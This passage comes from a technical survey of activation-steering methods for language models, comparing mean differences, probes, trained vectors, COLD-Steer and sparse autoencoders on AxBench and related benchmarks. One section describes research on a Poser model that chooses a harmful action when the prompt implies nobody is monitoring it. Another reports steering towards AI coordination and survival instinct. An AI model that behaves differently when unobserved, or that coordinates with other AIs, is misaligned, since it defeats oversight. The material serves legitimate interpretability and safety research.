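| Direction | Scores of the positive examples | Scores of the negative examples | Squared gap ÷ spread |
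|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the mean difference | 3 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 9 |
| (2,−1), the discriminant | 5 and 7 | 1 and −1 | 18 |

In the positive set, the first number rises with the second, so subtracting some of the second number improves the classifier by cancelling part of the variation due to topic. But if a second number of 1 means cookery and 3 means law, adding (2,−1) to an activation also pushes the model towards cookery, even though both sets contain the two topics equally. A good classifier's direction can include terms that correct for irrelevant variation, and steering with that direction adds those terms to the activation along with the terms for the behaviour.

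### Recursive feature machines and graded labels

Beaglehole and colleagues replace the linear probe with a nonlinear predictor called a recursive feature machine. It needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. For each layer, they take the activation xᵢ at the last token of each prompt and its label yᵢ, and fit a predictor of the form

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ)

K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)) / L)

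Here K measures how close two activations are, L sets how quickly closeness fades with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. The training examples nearest to z have the most influence on the prediction. M starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Choose the weights α₁, …, αₙ so that f reproduces the labels.
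2. At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples.

The new M stretches distances along the directions that affect the prediction, so the next round concentrates on them. After the last round, the top eigenvector of M becomes the steering vector for that layer. This is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average. Beaglehole and colleagues add one such vector at every layer. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, so it has to be set using the labels.

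If f were linear with weights w, its gradient would be w everywhere, and M would be wwᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along w. The recursive feature machine therefore generalises the linear probe. It probably shares the probe's weakness, since it also selects directions that help prediction.

Recursive feature machines do not always detect concepts better than simpler methods. On HaluEval, a test of spotting hallucinated answers, the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave 91.6% accuracy with a recursive feature machine, 92.0% with linear regression, 92.8% with a logistic probe and 77.3% with Zou and colleagues' principal-component method. On FAVA, another hallucination dataset, the recursive feature machine scored highest at 63.9%, while the other three methods scored 62.6%, 57.8% and 54.5%. For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues report success with some concepts on which earlier contrastive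 methods failed. Their targets range from programming languages to Shakespearean English.

A clearer advantage is that the labels can be graded. The fitting step works with any numbers, so a product review can keep its rating instead of becoming merely "positive" or "negative". Other methods handle graded labels as follows:

- Linear regression, used as a probe, accepts them directly.
- An ordinary logistic probe requires classes, so someone has to choose a cut-off.
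- The mean difference also requires a cut-off, after which a four-star review counts the same as a five-star one.
- A principal component can use ratings to choose its sign, but they have no influence on its direction.

### AxBench

The comparisons so far cover a few behaviours each. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, covers 500 concepts and is still the main reference point. The concepts come from a public list of sparse-autoencoder feature descriptions and include topics in ordinary text, code and mathematics. Each method received 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept.

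A language model wrote the examples. For a positive example, it answered an instruction while including the concept, even if that made the answer less coherent. For a negative example, it answered naturally without mentioning the concept. Wu and colleagues shared the negatives across concepts, so fewer had to be generated, but the positives had no matched negatives. The mean difference therefore lacked the control over topic and wording that pairs provide.

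They tested the vectors on instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If the score for concept, relevance or fluency is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with full marks for concept and relevance but only 1 for fluency scores 1.5. A vector therefore cannot score well if it makes the model repeat the concept endlessly or leaves a good answer unchanged.

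The judge is only moderately reliable. Yang and colleagues, who use the same scoring, describe a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, about as well as the people's scores correlated with each other (0.57). Scores for single answers are therefore noisy, but the noise matters much less in averages over 500 concepts.

The table gives average steering scores over two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

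| Method | Steering score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Principal component of the positive set | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The mean difference scored more than twice as high as the principal component or the probe, using the same examples. ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by training it partly on the model's outputs, scored more than twice as high as the mean difference. So a method can score much higher than those further down the table while still using one direction and 144 examples.

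The principal component here is the direction along which the positive examples vary most among themselves, which differs from Zou and colleagues' version. All 72 examples contain the concept, so the concept may contribute little to that variation compared with the subject of each instruction. One would therefore expect a low score.

The probe's result is more surprising, because probes detected the concepts almost exactly as well as mean differences did. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.940 for probes and 0.942 for mean differences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

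The most likely explanation is the one in the four-point example. AUROC depends only on how a vector ranks activations. A component that cancels noise improves the ranking, and a component along which activations barely vary hardly changes it. Steering, however, adds every component at full size, including those along which activations rarely move in normal use. Detection also relies on features that accompany the concept in the examples, whether or not changing them would change the model's answer. AxBench does not separate these causes. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their work on truthfulness, where probe weights steered less well than mean differences even on the attention heads with the most accurate probes.

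AxBench tests whether a model can bring up an unrelated topic while still answering the question. This is easy to request in a prompt but hard to achieve by adding a fixed vector to the activations, so AxBench's ranking of methods may not hold for behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, where the topic can stay the same.

### Later runs

Several groups have since reused the AxBench concepts, but most changed the data or scoring, so their absolute scores cannot be compared with the original ones.

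Yang and colleagues tested matched examples most directly. They used the same 500 concepts and two models, but gave each concept 72 true pairs, in which both answers respond to the same instruction. On a subset of 50 concepts in the smaller model, the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 out of 2, compared with 0.68 for ReFT-r1 and 0.96 for prompting. The mean difference also lowered fluency by 0.26. Linear probes and both kinds of principal component, including Zou and colleagues', improved the overall score by less than 0.1, even with matched examples.

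Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found the opposite order on 50 AxBench concepts, with principal components beating the mean difference by 0.53 to 0.48 on Gemma 2 9B and by 0.49 to 0.41 on Qwen3 8B. Their version keeps several components of the positive set instead of one, and they tuned every method's settings separately for each concept. A single-direction method closer to that of Zou and colleagues scored below the mean difference on both models, with 0.44 on Gemma and 0.33 on Qwen. On personality traits and emotions, the mean difference beat the multi-component version on Gemma but not on Qwen. The poor result for principal components in AxBench therefore seems to apply only to the first component.

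Xenos and colleagues' own method uses principal components as a filter on the mean difference. It needs labelled examples of other concepts as well as the target. Let Sₜ be the scatter matrix of the target concept, which records how far its activations lie from a common centre in each direction, and let S̄ be the average scatter matrix of the other concepts. The method has three steps:

1. Compute A = Sₜ − rS̄, where r sets how heavily to penalise variation that other concepts share.
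2. Keep the k directions in which A is largest. Along these, the target's activations spread out more than those of the other concepts.
3. Take the target's mean minus the average of all the concept means, and discard any part of it that lies outside those k directions.

On Gemma, this method scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference and 1.03 for prompting. Xenos and colleagues also tested it on deliberately unbalanced data, with about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector scored 0.543 without any topic labels. The method needs only a modest amount of additional data. Examples of five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and using 50 concepts did slightly worse than using 20. However, each concept needs enough examples to estimate a scatter matrix, so the method is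 a poor fit for someone with only a few examples.

Trained methods scored much higher in other experiments. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift of the activations scored 0.867 on the 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, while LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, scored 0.914 under the same conditions. This shows that a shift can come close to fine-tuning, but not that it would match AxBench's prompting score, because the experiment used shorter answers and different test instructions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes the ranking of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform the simple baselines.

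### Different vectors with similar effects

These results suggest that the choice of estimator matters a great deal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) present evidence that seems to contradict this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that many different vectors have the same effect, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which direction the model actually uses.

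For small steering strengths, the model's output scores change by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that converts a change in the activation into a change in the scores. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Suppose activations have two entries and J = (1,0), so only the first entry affects the output. Then (3,0) and (3,5) are equally good steering vectors, although they are 59 degrees apart. Real activations have thousands of entries, so there could be a great many such vectors. One gap in the proof is that it treats J as the same for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

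Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean difference and a first principal component from the same 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they pointed in very different directions. Yet classifiers gave similar trait ratings to texts steered with either vector. The absolute value of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was below 0.27 for all ten combinations of trait and model. Researchers usually call values under 0.2 negligible.

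Three of the ten cosines are negative, which is a good reason to doubt that the two vectors were equivalent. A negative cosine means that the positive examples score lower than the negative ones along the principal component, so these three vectors point away from the trait. Orienting them with labels, as in step 5 of Zou and colleagues' method, would have reversed them. If a vector pointing away from positive sentiment produced nearly the same sentiment as one pointing towards it, the simplest explanation is that neither had much effect.

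A second experiment added random vectors perpendicular to the mean difference. The trait scores again barely changed, but the model's output scores for the next token changed about as much as they had under steering. On Qwen, steering for formality moved the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. The perpendicular vectors therefore did not satisfy Jv₀ = 0, and they changed the output in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure.

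This also makes the results easier to reconcile with AxBench. Two vectors can produce the same amount of formality, but AxBench would give a lower score to one that damages fluency or relevance. Venkatesh and Kurapath's narrower conclusion, that success at steering does not prove a vector to be the model's own representation of a concept, is better supported. But the existence of many good vectors doesn't mean that every estimator finds one, and AxBench and its successors are better evidence for choosing a method.

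*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the link between directions and behaviours more directly. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths multiplies it. A second experiment produced two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Neither result would be possible if the change in output were αJv, because a larger α would only produce more of the same change, and adding two vectors would only add their changes together.

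Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is typical. A mean difference might never behave this way. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd too and that no agreed definition of "natural" favours them. Even if the vectors are unnatural, the result weakens the usual assumption that changing the steering strength changes only the size of the effect. A vector that passes its tests at one strength could do something else at another, so anyone who lets users adjust the strength needs tuning data that covers the whole available range.

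## Vectors optimised against target outputs

An algorithm can optimise a steering vector by adjusting it until the steered model gives a chosen text a high probability. This requires a prompt and a target text, while a negative set is optional. Mean differences, principal components and probes are instead derived from activations recorded while the model processes finished examples, without testing what the model writes once the vector is added.

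### Training a vector with the model frozen

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the target text. The usual loss is

L(v) = −[log P(y₁ | x; v) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁; v) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁; v)]

where each P is the probability of the next token when v is added to the activations at the chosen layer. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and target text with v added.
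2. Compute L from the probability of each target token, given the target tokens before it.
3. Work backwards through the layers above the steering point to find the gradient of L with respect to v.
4. Move v a small step against the gradient.

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the vector is learned. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the vector has 4,096 numbers, compared with roughly 7 billion weights in the model. With several examples, the optimisation minimises their average loss.

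In the earlier four-point example, the mean difference pointed along (1,0), while the model's score for the concept depended on β = (1,−2). If the log-odds of the target text equal that score, gradient descent moves v along (1,−2). A vector of length 1 in this direction raises the score by √5, or about 2.2, while (1,0) raises it by only 1. The argument for using the mean difference assumed that β was unknown, but gradient descent in effect measures β, at least for the training texts.

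In the same example, a longer vector always gives a lower L, so v would keep growing unless someone caps its length or stops the training. L also depends on the exact wording of the target, so a vector can lower L by making a stock opening phrase more likely, with little effect on the behaviour that the phrase was supposed to introduce.

### Positive responses alone

The simplest version, which Wu and colleagues call a supervised steering vector, minimises L on responses that contain the concept. It came last in AxBench, with a steering score of 0.026. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) links such failures to fixing the steering strength at 1 throughout training.

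ReFT-r1, the strongest steering method in AxBench, also trains on target responses. It learns a direction w of length 1 and calculates the strength from the text itself. Each token i gets a detection score, and the average of the k highest scores in the text sets how much of w to add:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w)

hᵢ' = hᵢ + (average of the k largest scores) × w

The loss is L plus λ times the sum of all the scores outside the top k. This extra term, which uses no labels, favours a direction on which only a few tokens score highly, so that w can also serve as a detector. After training, Wu and colleagues drop the calculated strength and add αw like any other steering vector.

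They suggest that ReFT-r1 may do so much better than the plain version because it learns detection and steering together. There could also be simpler reasons: ReFT-r1 sees many different strengths during training, and its vector cannot grow without limit. Later work gives some support to the idea that varying the strength helps. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training is considerably more stable when the strength is drawn at random from a preset list.

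### Preferred and rejected responses

Adding a rejected response to each prompt gives the optimiser an output to move away from. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* as bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. They had noticed a problem with mean differences taken at answer letters. One training question was whether to keep buried gold secretly or report it. They appended the letter for keeping it, added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue the text. The model advised against claiming the gold, so the activation at the letter evidently did not capture a disposition to seek wealth.

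BiPO uses complete answers instead. For a question q with preferred response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × [gain(r⁺) − gain(r⁻)])

gain(r) = log P(r | q; v) − log P(r | q)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With v = 0, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.693. If v makes the preferred response three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference in gains is log 6, or 1.79, and the loss falls to 0.608. At random, about half of the training steps subtract v and swap the two responses, so the vector also learns to work in reverse.

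Cao and colleagues used 307 to 642 questions for each of four personas and 700 for hallucination. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4's average rating for power-seeking was 1.67 out of 4 without steering, 1.20 with the vector subtracted and 2.38 with it added. Adding the hallucination vector raised the hallucination rating from 1.37 to 2.64. BiPO produced a wider range of ratings than mean differences computed from either answer letters or free-text pairs, so the format of the examples probably does not explain all of the improvement. However, GPT-4 rated each answer alongside sample answers from the same dataset, so the ratings may overstate the effect of a vector that had picked up the dataset's wording.

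BiPO may suit mild changes better than drastic ones. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that it keeps the steered model too close to the original, and the formula makes this plausible. Suppose the preferred response starts out e⁵⁰ times less likely than the rejected one, as it might if an answer about programming has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Once the difference in gains reaches 30, the pressure to increase it further has dropped to about a tenth of its initial level, but the preferred response is still e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times less likely than the rejected one.

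Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the steered probabilities directly:

score = m × (average log-probability per token of r⁺) − (average log-probability per token of r⁻)

The multiplier m is at least 1, and is larger when the unsteered model assigns r⁺ an especially low probability. One half of the loss raises this score when v is added. The other half favours the ordinary response when each activation's component along v is removed, so the same vector can also be used to suppress the concept.

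AxBench's examples were not paired, so Wu, Yu and colleagues generated an ordinary response to each of the 72 positive instructions for a concept. With these 72 pairs, RePS beat both BiPO and training on positive responses across Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but it did worse than prompting. Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that vectors optimised with BiPO no longer beat prompting at making a version of Gemini 1.5, a large commercial model, more truthful.

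### Gradient cost and settings

A mean difference needs one forward run per example, or 1,284 runs for the 642 power-seeking pairs. Cao and colleagues went through the same pairs 20 times on Llama 2, which takes 25,680 forward runs and as many backward ones. This is manageable, since all their experiments ran on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It becomes harder to manage for someone who wants thousands of vectors or has to repeat the training with different settings.

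Optimising a vector also means choosing a learning rate, a starting vector and a stopping point, besides the layer and the strength, and any of these can be chosen badly. Cao and colleagues used 20 passes through the persona data for Llama 2 and 5 for Mistral 7B, but a single pass through TruthfulQA for both.

Bao and colleagues try to reduce this work by training the strength α together with v. Because only the product αv affects the model, training can adjust one factor and leave the other almost unchanged. They analyse what happens as n, the number of entries in an activation, becomes very large. To keep training both factors without the product exploding, the learning rate for v should shrink in proportion to 1/√n and the rate for α should grow in proportion to √n. This determines how the rates scale with n but not their exact values, which still require some search.

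That search runs once for each layer of a model, and its result is reused for every later vector. AxBench instead tries 14 strengths for each concept, which takes 140 answers. Joint training could therefore remove most of the tuning data that each new behaviour requires. Bao and colleagues also found on AxBench that a jointly trained vector added at only a few prompt tokens outperformed the usual kind, which is added at every token.

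### Training on one example

Contrastive methods require examples of the behaviour. In 2025, Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan considered a model for which these can't be collected, because it behaves well on nearly every input but harmfully on a few that nobody has found. Its developers may still be able to write a harmful response themselves, then take an ordinary prompt and optimise a vector against that response.

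Dunefsky and Cohan tried three objectives. Promotion minimises L, so it makes a target text more likely. Suppression makes a text less likely, and a mixed objective promotes one text while suppressing another. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, write the suppression loss as

−[log(1 − P(y₁ | x; v)) + … + log(1 − P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁; v))]

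before adding a further term of their own.

The main test used a model from Poser, a set of models trained either to behave well or to pretend to. The model chose a harmful action when the prompt implied nobody was monitoring it, and a benign action otherwise. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on a single prompt that normally produced the benign choice. The table shows how often the best vector changed the model's choice on test prompts.

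| Unsteered choice | Changed when vector added | Changed when vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful | 15.9% | 83.4% |

An ideal vector would score 100% in the top left and bottom right, and zero elsewhere. This one comes fairly close. The bottom-right figure is the most impressive because training included no prompt on which the model misbehaved. Poser had tested a contrastive vector built only from benign prompts, which produced harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

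Judging the method by its best vector overstates its performance, because results varied with the training prompt. A typical longer vector also performed well, but choosing the best one requires test data. In the situation that motivates the work, developers could use only the top row of the table, because they would not know any prompts that trigger the harmful choice.

A single training example can also leave the target behaviour ambiguous. In preliminary runs at later layers, the optimiser found a vector that reversed the model's choice on every prompt. This vector fits the training example perfectly, because the harmful action in that example is also the option the model would not otherwise choose.

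In another case study, some single-example vectors weakened refusals on many unseen requests, while others trained in the same way had much less effect.

Transfer was least successful for self-correction. If someone starts Gemma 2 2B's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and the truth. Vectors trained to suppress this removed the phrase from every answer, but the model still switched to the truth, now without warning. The vectors appear to have learned the wording instead of the behaviour. Training on a single example may not be to blame, because a mean-difference vector had the same result. Dunefsky and Cohan concluded that the base model could already return to the truth before it was trained as an assistant.

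Vectors trained on different examples of the same behaviour also had very low cosine similarity. This fits the earlier evidence that many directions can produce similar effects, so researchers cannot check a single-example vector by testing whether a second example gives the same direction.

Shi and colleagues measured how much the choice of example matters in a model that describes images. Their score is the average of two percentages, the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image and the share of mentioned objects that are missing. The score was 33.5 without steering and 30.3 with a separate vector optimised for each image. A vector optimised for one randomly chosen image and applied to 500 others gave an average of 32.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The average improvement over no steering was 1.5, about the same size as the variation between examples.

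They therefore choose the training example by sampling several answers to each question in a pool, scoring the answers, and picking the question whose scores vary most, on the theory that the model is least certain about that question. They still train the vector on one example, but choosing that example requires a pool of questions and a way to score the answers.

### COLD-Steer

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses gradients without training a vector. It estimates how one step of fine-tuning on a few examples would change the activations for a new prompt, then adds that change to them. The method does not permanently change the model's weights.

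Their stronger version first adds up the gradients of the loss over the N examples, giving g. For each new prompt x, it runs the model once with its ordinary weights and once with very slightly altered ones. If Z(x; θ) is the activation at the chosen layer, the method adds

−(η / εN) × [Z(x; θ + εg) − Z(x; θ)]

where ε is one millionth and η acts as the steering strength. The addition depends on the prompt, so this is not a fixed steering vector. A lighter version assumes that every example would affect every prompt equally. It adds minus the average gradient with respect to the activations, which is essentially an optimised vector stopped after its first step.

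The loss can use pairs or positive examples alone. The table gives the proportion of multiple-choice questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat favoured the answer showing the behaviour. Every steering method had 50 examples. "COLD-Steer" refers to the stronger version of that method.

| Behaviour | No steering | Mean difference, pairs | Trained vector, pairs | COLD-Steer, pairs | COLD-Steer, positives only |
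|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Corrigibility | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Hallucination | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Myopic reward | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

With pairs, COLD-Steer scored higher than the mean difference on six of the seven behaviours and averaged 0.84 against 0.72. With positives alone, it averaged 0.79, scoring higher than the mean difference on three behaviours, lower on three and the same on one. Most of its lead in that average came from AI coordination.

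The trained vector is a weak baseline here. Sharma and Trivedi trained it for two passes through 50 examples in batches of eight, which is 14 updates. Cao and colleagues made about 3,200 updates for their power-seeking vector. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a properly trained vector would do with 50 examples.

The gains were smaller in free text. On the same model, a judge model rated the text 2.9 out of 10 on average without steering, 3.0 with the mean difference and 3.5 with COLD-Steer. On the base version of Llama 2 7B, COLD-Steer beat the mean difference on only three of the seven behaviours. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the hallucination rating from 0.8 to almost 10 but lowered the corrigibility rating from 6.5 to 2.3.

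COLD-Steer can also be very sensitive to its settings. For hallucination on the base model, its accuracy was 0.48, 0.78 and 0.50 at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, while the mean difference's accuracy stayed between 0.68 and 0.70. Moving from layer 15 to layer 20 raised COLD-Steer's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.78. Fifty extraction examples may be enough, but finding the settings at which they work still requires tuning data. The stronger version must also store a gradient for billions of weights and run the model twice on each prompt. In the paired tests, it took about 43% longer than the mean difference and about a third less time than the trained vector.

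Optimising a vector against a loss can use data without positive and negative sets, which the mean difference requires. Sharma and Trivedi took ten survey questions, each with a demographic group's distribution of answers, and tried to make the model's answers match. For Black respondents, the lighter version cut the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions, from 2.43 to 0.86. The stronger version largely failed at this task, and the reasons remain unclear.

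### Training on prefixes without answers

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses no target texts. A person chooses two words, such as "honest" and "dishonest", and a template inserts them into 800 pairs of prompts similar to the honesty pairs of Zou and colleagues. Each prompt stops before the answer, so nobody has to write or label answers.

The method trains an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, with a switch that takes the values +1 and −1. Let d be the difference between the two prompts' activations in the original model, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference at the two settings. The main part of the loss contains

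cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

which reaches its minimum of −1 when the two changes point in opposite directions along d. Other terms limit how far the output probabilities can move and require the two settings to have opposite effects on the model's preferences. The product is the same whichever setting makes the model more honest, so a small validation set is needed to identify it.

Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, using an F1 score that rewards intended changes of answer and penalises reversed or irrelevant ones. On Gemma 3 1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by a language model, 4.5 for a simple prompt and zero for activation addition. It changed 30% of the answers to honesty questions, but also 47% of the answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, so its effect was hardly specific to honesty. Simple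 prompting changed 13% of the control answers.

Results also vary between random starting points, and on Gemma 3 4B the score with default settings was only 5.5. Training takes about an hour per value on an A100 for a model of that size. The score also depends heavily on the adapter, falling from 21.4 to 1.0 when Clark used LoRA instead in separate runs on the 1B model. So it is still unclear whether the same unlabelled prefixes could train an ordinary steering vector.

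## Methods that need no labelled examples of the behaviour

Someone who wants to steer a model may have only a name for the behaviour and no examples of it. AntiPaSTO needs no labelled answers, but it still trains on hundreds of prompts built around the behaviour. The methods in this section require even less from the user, usually because other people have already done a lot of work. The exception is unsupervised search, where the user does the labelling at the end.

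| Method | What the user supplies | What someone else has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A word or phrase to search for | A dictionary trained on unlabelled activations, with a description of each entry |
| Jacobian-lens vector | One or more words | An average over about 1,000 unlabelled prompts |
| Single neuron | A word or phrase to search for | Descriptions of the neurons |
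| HyperSteer | A description of the behaviour | Sample answers for about 16,000 other concepts |
| Anchor transfer | The name of the behaviour | Labelled pairs for that behaviour, run through other models |
| Unsupervised search | At least one prompt, and labels for the results | Nothing |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Suppose an activation is x = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The SAE could write x as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Training favours the latter because it uses one direction instead of two.

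In general, the SAE computes a strength zᵢ for each dictionary direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_Kd_K + b

where b is a learned constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of strengths that are not zero)

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few entries. Neither needs labels, so ordinary text is enough to train an SAE, but training takes a great deal of text and computing. Google DeepMind has already trained and released a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope. Some of its dictionaries have about 131,000 entries, or "features", for activations of 3,584 numbers.

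Training gives each feature a direction but no description. A language model then reads the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts these descriptions for Gemma Scope. A user can search them for "baseball", pick a feature and steer with its direction.

The simplest way to steer is to add αd to the activations, as with any steering vector. *Steering LLMs?* instead holds the chosen feature f at a fixed strength α. It replaces z_f with α in the sum, then adds back the error x − x̂, so that the SAE's imperfect copying does not affect the model. The result is

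x' = x + (α − z_f)d_f

In the example, raising the third feature from 2 to 5 adds 3 × (0.6,0.8) and gives (3,4). The formula adds the full αd_f at tokens where the feature is inactive and weakens the feature where its activation already exceeds α.

An SAE also has a second set of weights, which it uses to calculate the strengths. Like the probe weights discussed earlier, these weights detect features and can include terms that only cancel out noise, so people steer with the dictionary directions instead.

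### Choosing a feature can bring labels back

A description based on the passages that activate a feature may not predict what changing the feature does. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when they multiplied its strength by a negative number. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, three candidate features looked related to blue, but neither the passages that activated one of them nor its later effects were specific to blue.

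One way to choose between candidate features is to test them on labelled examples. AxBench tried this, although each of its concepts already came with an SAE feature. In the AxBench results that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the supplied feature scored 0.151 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.191 on Gemma 2 9B, while the feature that best separated the labelled examples scored 0.132 and 0.186. The labels didn't help, probably because the feature that best detects a concept is often not the best one for steering.

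*Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, used labels differently and reported much better steering. Its labelled data came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". It matched features to tags in three steps:

1. For each feature, measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active. Predict that the post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold.
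2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, trying thresholds from 5% to 95% and keeping the best score for each pair of feature and tag.
3. Discard tags with too few posts (the cut-off was 50) and features with little effect on the model's output. Keep the 50 pairs with the highest scores.

The score in step 2 is a modified F1 score:

2TP / (2TP + k × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts on which the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number on which it predicts a tag the user did not give, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The multiplier k depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, the chosen settings make k about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten misses. This favours high thresholds, which suits the data because users often leave out a tag for something they mention only in passing. For example, a post about applying for a PhD might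 mention Europe without having the tag "Europe".

On several forums, the chosen features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored 0.602 on this model, but not as well as prompting, which scored 1.075. They did about three times as well as the SAE features in the original benchmark.

Several things changed at once, which makes it hard to credit the SAEs with all of the improvement:

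- The concepts were short tags instead of AxBench's longer feature descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on them, so they were probably easier.
- The SAEs were sparser, with about ten features active at a time. Less sparse SAEs did about as well, so this probably mattered little.
- Each feature got its own steering strength, chosen from 20 values using 20 answers at each. That is 400 answers per feature, compared with 140 per concept in AxBench.
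- The method chose the concepts as well as the features. A tag with no good feature simply dropped out.

Easier concepts explain only part of the improvement. On the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears in the answer, the selected features scored almost as well as prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia's descriptions had scored far below it. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the procedure seems to find features that are better for steering.

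The last change in the list matters most to someone who wants to steer a particular behaviour. AxBench tested whether a method can steer towards a concept that someone else has chosen, while *Steering LLMs?* tested whether an SAE contains some features that steer well and have accurate names. An SAE can do well on the second test without having a useful feature for, say, sycophancy.

The approach also loses the main advantage of SAEs, that they need no labels, because each tag requires about 50 labelled posts, close to the 72 positive examples per concept in AxBench. One could compute a mean difference from the same posts, but *Steering LLMs?* did not, so it is unclear whether the SAE adds anything once the labels are available. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

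Some of the scores may be too low. For example, a feature labelled as ornithology led the model to begin a biography of Walt Disney by calling him a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge model scored this answer zero for the presence of the concept.

### Vectors from concept words

The Jacobian lens starts from a word and gives a direction for it, so the direction doesn't have to be named afterwards, as an SAE feature does. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the lens as a way to read activations, by finding which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

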